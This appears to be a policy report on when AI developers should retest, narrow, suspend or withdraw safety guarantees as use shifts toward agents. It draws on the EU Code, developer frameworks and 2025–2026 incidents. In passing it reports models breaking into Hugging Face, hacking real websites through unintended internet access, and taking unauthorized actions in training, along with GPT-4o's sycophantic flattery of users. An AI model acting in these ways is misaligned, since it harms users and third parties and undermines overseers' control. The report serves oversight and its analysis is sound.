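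The Code also covers much less than a typical guarantee. It deals with systemic risks, mainly weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation. A rise in wrongly deleted emails would not require a new report unless it pointed to one of those risks.

CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office showed companies how analysing use after release can support monitoring and risk assessment. In late August the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of questions concerned how developers monitor models on the market.

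### The developers' own frameworks

The largest developers also publish frameworks for managing the most severe risks. These respond mainly to what a model can do. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits the company to a risk report on its deployed models every three to six months. Anthropic will also publish an analysis between reports if it deploys a significantly more capable model or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy does not list a change in how customers use an existing model as a reason for such an analysis.

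One entry under "Capability or usage threshold" in Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could cross that threshold because an organisation gave it more access. Anthropic would normally disclose this in its next scheduled report. Each report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so a change that began just after that date could go unreported for about seven months, far longer than Codex took to become the main form of use in two OpenAI departments.

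The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as new features, if they make the earlier assessment inapplicable. This would include many launches, but not a shift caused by users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, new data can also reopen an assessment, so usage data could prompt one, though nobody is required to act on them. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian law and the EU Code. eWeek reported that by August OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

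The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows post-release monitoring to prompt an update to a model's safety case, but it does not specify how much usage must change before the company must update it.

### Who decides that a trigger has gone off

In all these frameworks, the developer decides whether its own triggers have been met, even though a re-evaluation may delay a product or embarrass the people who approved it. At OpenAI, according to The Decoder, an internal safety group makes recommendations and management decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the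 same risks anyway.

The EU Code partly separates these roles. The executives who run research or products own the risks. Under the Code's model structure, another executive, who must not be responsible for research or products, monitors how they manage those risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of these rules, focuses on this division of responsibility because it found the greatest need for clarification there. Small companies need only assign the monitoring to one executive, who may also run the product.

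Outside reviewers can help if they are free to disagree. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and it warns against choosing teams whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. But it requires a full external review only when the trust requests one, or when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is the report of an AI Office workshop on the same problem.

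When a company decides for itself whether to re-evaluate, numerical thresholds make that judgement harder to abuse. A threshold such as health questions passing 11% of turns leaves less room for argument than a rule about "material" changes. The company could give its thresholds to an outside body before monitoring starts, then send it the monthly counts. It should also record every time a threshold is crossed, including when it decides not to act, and give a dated reason whenever it changes one. The outside body should also see how the company calculated the thresholds, since they could be too lenient.

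### Safety cases with monitored assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in other industries usually write one before release and seldom revise it. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed software to help developers keep the argument up to date. They borrowed two ideas from work on autonomous vehicles: writing the argument so that a computer can check parts of it against the current system, and attaching safety performance indicators, which are measurements with set limits, to its claims.

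The invented company's guarantee for inbox use might rest on the assumption that users approve at least 90% of deletions. The company would link the monthly approval rate to that assumption. If the rate fell to 70%, the software would mark the assumption and every claim that depended on it as broken. The claim about writing help would stand, because it doesn't depend on deletions. Staff would then know which tests to repeat, which they couldn't learn from a general alarm about changed use.

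Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a safety case template for cyberattacks, so it still needs a trial on a product whose use is changing. They also stress that the original argument has to be correct. If the company never recorded the assumption behind its chat tests that a person would carry out every action, it would have no indicator to show when that stopped being true.

### The example of medical devices

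The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires triggers of this kind. A manufacturer must have a plan for monitoring each device after it goes on sale, with indicators and threshold values for reassessing whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. The manufacturer must report serious incidents individually. It must also report a statistically significant increase in minor incidents if the increase could affect that balance, and it must choose the method for detecting such an increase in advance.

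Under the regulation, manufacturers collect clinical data after release partly to identify systematic misuse or "off-label" use (use outside the device's stated purpose) and to check that the stated purpose is still correct. If a hospital regularly used an adult heart monitor on infants, that would be a new use category in this report's terms.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-enabled devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the software changes the maker intends to make, how it will test them and what effects it expects. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. An AI developer could similarly agree on the tests for an email tool before building it, so that they would be harder to relax as the launch date approached.

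The main difference is that a medical device has a stated purpose, so its maker can recognise when it is used for something else. A general-purpose assistant has no stated purpose, so its use has to be compared with its baseline record instead. Doctors and hospitals also report many device incidents, but nobody has a comparable duty to report an assistant's mistakes, such as deleting the wrong message.

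### Calendar, events or continuous monitoring

Supporters of a fixed review calendar value its predictability. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter used this argument when they recommended reviewing the Code itself at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. For a guarantee, a calendar also ensures a review even if nobody notices or admits a change, so the review can catch a shift that no indicator measures. But with reviews every six months, a change that begins at a random time goes unreviewed for three months on average, long enough for a use that doubles every month to grow eightfold.

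The case for event triggers is that testing should follow risk. Under the Code's principles, companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. A company with stable use would save the cost of an unnecessary test, while one that added email in the second week of a testing cycle would re-test without waiting for the cycle to end. Event triggers work only if the company has anticipated the event and can detect it.

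Anthropic argues that evaluations before release can't fully describe an agent's autonomy, because that autonomy emerges only in deployment. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade article on the July meeting, describes the AI Office's approach as a move from a snapshot to ongoing observation. Anthropic also warns against rules that require one form of supervision, such as human approval of every action. A trigger based on approvals alone could penalise people for switching from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed, even if they were just as able to intervene.

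Continuous monitoring produces figures, but no one has to act on them unless someone has set a threshold. Event triggers use the monitoring data and require action when a threshold is crossed. For a service that changes as fast as AI agents have, the company needs both, plus a review every three months in case its signals miss something.

The calendar review should also cover the triggers. The EU Code requires companies to reassess their whole framework at least once a year, and to consider how they expect people to use their models over the following 12 months. At its review, the invented company could ask which tools it plans to connect next, which uses its staff have already adopted, and whether it has a signal for each. For example, if it planned to let the assistant make payments, it would need to add unapproved transfers to the table before customers could use that feature.

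## Retesting, narrowing, suspending or withdrawing the guarantee

When a trigger goes off, the company has to decide whether it can keep stating its guarantee while it investigates. The decision depends on whether new evidence contradicts the guarantee or the old evidence has merely stopped applying.

### False guarantees and unsupported ones

Suppose the company checks 100,000 current turns, chosen at random, against its limit of 10 failures per 100,000. Sixteen or more failures would show with 95% confidence that the guarantee is false, and four or fewer would support it. A count from 5 to 15 would be inconclusive, because the true rate could plausibly be on either side of the limit.

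The company should stop stating a guarantee that is no longer supported, even though it may well be true, because the company would be claiming 95% confidence without the evidence for it. Customers may also have dropped their own checks because of the guarantee, and they need to know it is unsupported before anything goes wrong.

Anthropic corrected a safety claim on similar grounds in August 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Its February risk report had rated the risk from its models "very low" but had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Neither the bioweapon filters nor the logging had run on those platforms for eleven months, and about 50,000 people had generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had a model search all the human messages. Staff set aside the flagged transcripts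 that came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests, read the remaining 62, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised the February rating to "low" and concluded that similar gaps were more likely than it had thought.

Support can also weaken gradually. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models scored too high on most of its autonomy tests for the tests to show their limits. Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out its threshold for automated research was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still judged Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold, but it published a sabotage risk report on the model, which its policy would have required only above the threshold.

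### Two defaults

While the evidence is unclear, the company can either keep the guarantee until someone refutes it or suspend it until the system passes a new test.

The best argument for letting the guarantee stand is that usage changes all the time, mostly without much effect. In OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations, no category's failure rate changed by more than a factor of about 2.5 over a few months of ordinary drift. A test of 400,000 turns keeps most of its value when a few people find a new use for the assistant. If the guarantee lapsed at every change, customers would learn to ignore the lapses.

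Expiry dates can also make tests worse. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and said the delay had improved their quality. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

The argument for letting the guarantee lapse is that a false one can go undetected for a long time. A betting test needs about 120,000 correctly labelled turns to detect a doubling of the assistant's failure rate, which takes more than two years if staff label 1,000 turns a week. Individual failures can also go unnoticed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic discovered the three resulting hacks of real websites only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Customers can't run such searches themselves,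 so it is reasonable to expect the developer to prove its claim again.

OpenAI adopted a strict rule of this kind for its own research in August 2026. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The choice between the defaults can be made by comparing their costs. If there is a 10% chance that the guarantee is false, and a false guarantee would cost customers $200,000 a month in lost data, letting it stand costs them $20,000 a month on average. Letting it lapse is better if the restrictions and extra checks cost less than that. The comparison favours a lapse when failures are irreversible or hard to see, and when the use is new. It favours letting the guarantee stand when only the shares of tested uses have changed and the measured failure rate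 is far below the limit.

The company can set different defaults for different uses. Its guarantee could stand for writing help and health questions while they stay within the shares it has calculated, and lapse for inbox use if that rises above the tolerance.

### Five responses, from mildest to most severe

The table applies the responses to the assistant's inbox feature.

| Response | Evidence that warrants it | Who must be told | What restores the full guarantee |
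|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted retest | A trigger has gone off, but inbox use is within its tolerance | The test team and the managers who approved the guarantee | It stands unless the test goes badly |
| Narrowing | Inbox use has passed its tolerance, but the old uses still match the baseline record | Customers and anyone else who relies on the guarantee | A successful test of inbox use and a new baseline record |
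| Limiting the new use | Inbox use would pass its tolerance before testing ends, or its failures are irreversible | Users of the feature, and customers who were promised it | It stands under the cap, which rises with each successful test |
| Suspension | The company can't tell which uses a problem affects | All customers, the board, and regulators where the law or a code requires it | An explanation of the problem, working monitoring and a check that the old test still applies |
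| Withdrawal | A test shows that the guarantee is false, or its support has gone and no retest is close | Everyone who received the guarantee, and the public if the company published it | Only a new guarantee, based on a new test |

A targeted retest covers only the new use, but it may still be large. The assistant's old test left little room under the limit, so the company would need about 3,800 cases without a failure before inbox use could grow to 1% of turns.

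Narrowing works only if people can tell which uses the guarantee still covers, so the assistant should show a notice when someone opens the inbox feature. The company must also recalculate the failure rate for the remaining chats. If people have moved their simple writing requests to the inbox agent, health questions will make up a larger share of those chats.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the areas where ChatGPT's safeguards needed strengthening. A developer in that position could restrict its guarantee to short conversations while it tested long ones. OpenAI had no formal guarantee to narrow, but it did build a new test set of difficult long conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that OpenAI's latest models were over 95% reliable on that set.

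Repeated narrowing can leave a guarantee that is true but not very useful. On OpenRouter, a guarantee restricted to non-agentic use would have covered 99.7% of tokens in January 2025 and 23.2% in September 2026. A company that narrows its guarantee should therefore publish the share of current use that the guarantee still covers.

A developer can keep the whole guarantee while it tests the new use by limiting how much of that use it allows. The developer in the earlier example, with a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 and a tested rate of 1 in 20,000, could let the new use reach 1% of the total after 600 failure-free cases, and 5% after 2,900. It could enforce each cap with a waiting list or a daily quota, although the first people on a waiting list tend to be enthusiasts, whose use may not resemble later use. It could also limit the damage from each failure, for instance by keeping deleted emails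 for 30 days.

Suspending a guarantee means telling people not to rely on it for now. The product can stay available, although a company that can't explain an incident may want to pause both. Two developers paused parts of their own research in the summer of 2026, and their experience shows how work can resume in stages. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August while smaller runs provided more evidence about the model's behaviour.

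Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 1 September most training had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. A company that suspends a guarantee should likewise write down its criteria for restoring it before the pressure to resume builds.

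Withdrawal needs the widest notice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to keeping to the safeguards it has described or reporting noteworthy departures, generally in its next risk report. That report could be six months away, which is too long for a customer relying on a guarantee. The withdrawal notice should give the date and the reason, so that customers can work out which of their decisions depended on the guarantee.

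A company that wants to raise its limit from 10 failures to 15 should withdraw the old guarantee and openly issue the weaker one. Thezvi accepts that developers may loosen their rules on good evidence, but argues that they should need much stronger evidence when they face a pending event, because they will tend to rationalise.

### How large the retest must be

If agents have grown to 16.5% of the same developer's sessions, they can fail at most about 3.5 times in 10,000 before the overall rate exceeds the limit. Let *p* be the agent's true failure rate. The chance that *n* independent trials contain no failure is

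(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*).

This chance is 5% when *np* is about 3, which gives the "rule of three":

failure-free trials needed ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable failure rate.

The limit before rounding is 3.53 in 10,000, so the developer needs 3 ÷ 0.000353, or about 8,500 trials.

A good agent can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, well inside the limit, it still has a 57% chance of failing at least once in 8,500 trials. With a larger test of 17,800 trials, the developer could accept up to two failures, and the same agent would pass about 74% of the time.

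The developer must choose the test's size before starting and must not simply rerun the test after each failure. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the smaller test by luck in one attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten.

For an agent, each trial is a whole session, which makes the test expensive. If a session consists of 200 requests of the average size for agents on OpenRouter, 8,500 sessions use about 82 billion tokens, which cost $82,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Someone also has to decide whether each session failed, which takes about 1,400 hours at ten minutes a session. An automatic judge is faster, but if it misses half of all failures, the developer needs 17,000 sessions without a detected failure to support the same limit.

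Counting tool calls as trials would require far fewer sessions, since 43 sessions of 200 calls contain 8,600 calls, but it would bound only the failure rate per call. An agent that fails on 3.5 calls in 10,000 fails in about 7% of 200-call sessions. The calls also aren't independent, because an agent that picks the wrong folder at step 5 may still be working in it at step 200.

Whole sessions can be too similar as well. Suppose the testers write 850 tasks and run each one ten times. If all ten runs of a task always ended the same way, the test would be worth only 850 trials and would support a limit of 35 failures in 10,000. A more realistic assumption is that runs of the same task are partly correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, a standard approximation gives

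8,500 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 2,300 effective trials,

and a limit of about 13 in 10,000. New tasks, with different files and instructions, are therefore worth more than repeats of old ones.

Even varied tasks share a test environment. OpenAI notes that a single agent run can depend on hundreds of tool calls, the state of a code repository, network responses and temporary faults. If a simulated mailbox never times out, 8,500 trials provide no evidence about what the agent does when a real mailbox times out. The simulated tools in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation could miss such details too, but live tests have risks of their own. Axios reported that in one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a misconfigured outside test environment gave a model internet access.

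### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented reversal by a developer followed a change in the model rather than in how people used it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff spent two days watching early use, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed its instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

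Usage evidence after the launch therefore did prompt the rollback. Before the launch, however, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, and measures such as their ratings and usage patterns suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, so it had no evidence that could have supported a guarantee about it.

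A change in use made the fault more serious. OpenAI called the growth of "deeply personal advice" one of its biggest lessons and said it had seen less of this a year earlier. It gave no figures and didn't present the growth as the reason for the rollback. Monitoring the mix of uses could have shown that personal advice needed its own tests, but not that the new model was sycophantic.

OpenAI could fix the problem quickly because it still had the previous model to go back to. Going back is less useful when people have adopted a new use, since the older model may never have been tested on it either.

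### Tests for emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI expanded its standard safety tests for future models to cover emotional reliance on ChatGPT and mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had reported 500 million weekly users that spring, and even at that number, 0.15% would be 750,000 people.

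OpenAI used real conversations to estimate the size of the problem and lists them among its tools for understanding where risks arise. But it doesn't give a share or growth rate that prompted the new tests. It also consulted more than 170 clinicians, and concern about the subject went back at least to the GPT-4o rollback. According to the published account, then, usage data informed the work, but there is no evidence there that a change in use triggered it.

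OpenAI also ran the new tests on its August model, which it had released before the tests existed. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), this model gave acceptable answers in 50.7% of the emotional reliance cases and 27.3% of the mental health cases. The updated October model reached 97.6% and 92.6%. Any claim that the August model handled such conversations safely would have lacked support at launch, and these scores would have been a strong reason to exclude such conversations from a guarantee.

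Like OpenAI's other deliberately difficult tests, these don't show how often the model failed in practice. If a guarantee allows 1 failure in 10,000 messages and the tested rate for other uses is 1 in 20,000, a use that makes up 0.03% of messages could fail about 17% of the time without breaking the guarantee. OpenAI estimates that the update reduced undesired replies about emotional reliance by about 80% in real traffic, but it doesn't give the rate before or after, so readers can't tell whether either the old or the updated model would have stayed under 17%.

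### Safety claims revised in 2026

There is no clear known case of a developer revising a safety claim in 2026 because agentic use of an existing model had grown. The closest is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Claude Mythos Preview. It rates the risk of the model causing serious harm through its own actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". One of its main findings is that people used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model. Anthropic also states that the likelihood of such harm depends on how models are used, and rises when they do substantial technical work with little human oversight.

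However, Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, and the same finding covers both the greater capability and the change in use. Because the jump in capability was unusually large, Anthropic gave less weight to its good experience with earlier models. Anthropic's own staff accounted for most of the use, as only a small group of customers had access. The update therefore shows that a developer considered agentic use when assessing a new model, but not how much that use contributed to the higher rating.

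In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The stated reason, according to The Next Web, was uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not growth in customers' use of agents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It had also asked a Claude model with access to internal documents to review the draft. In the published review, the model described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior staff on both sides.
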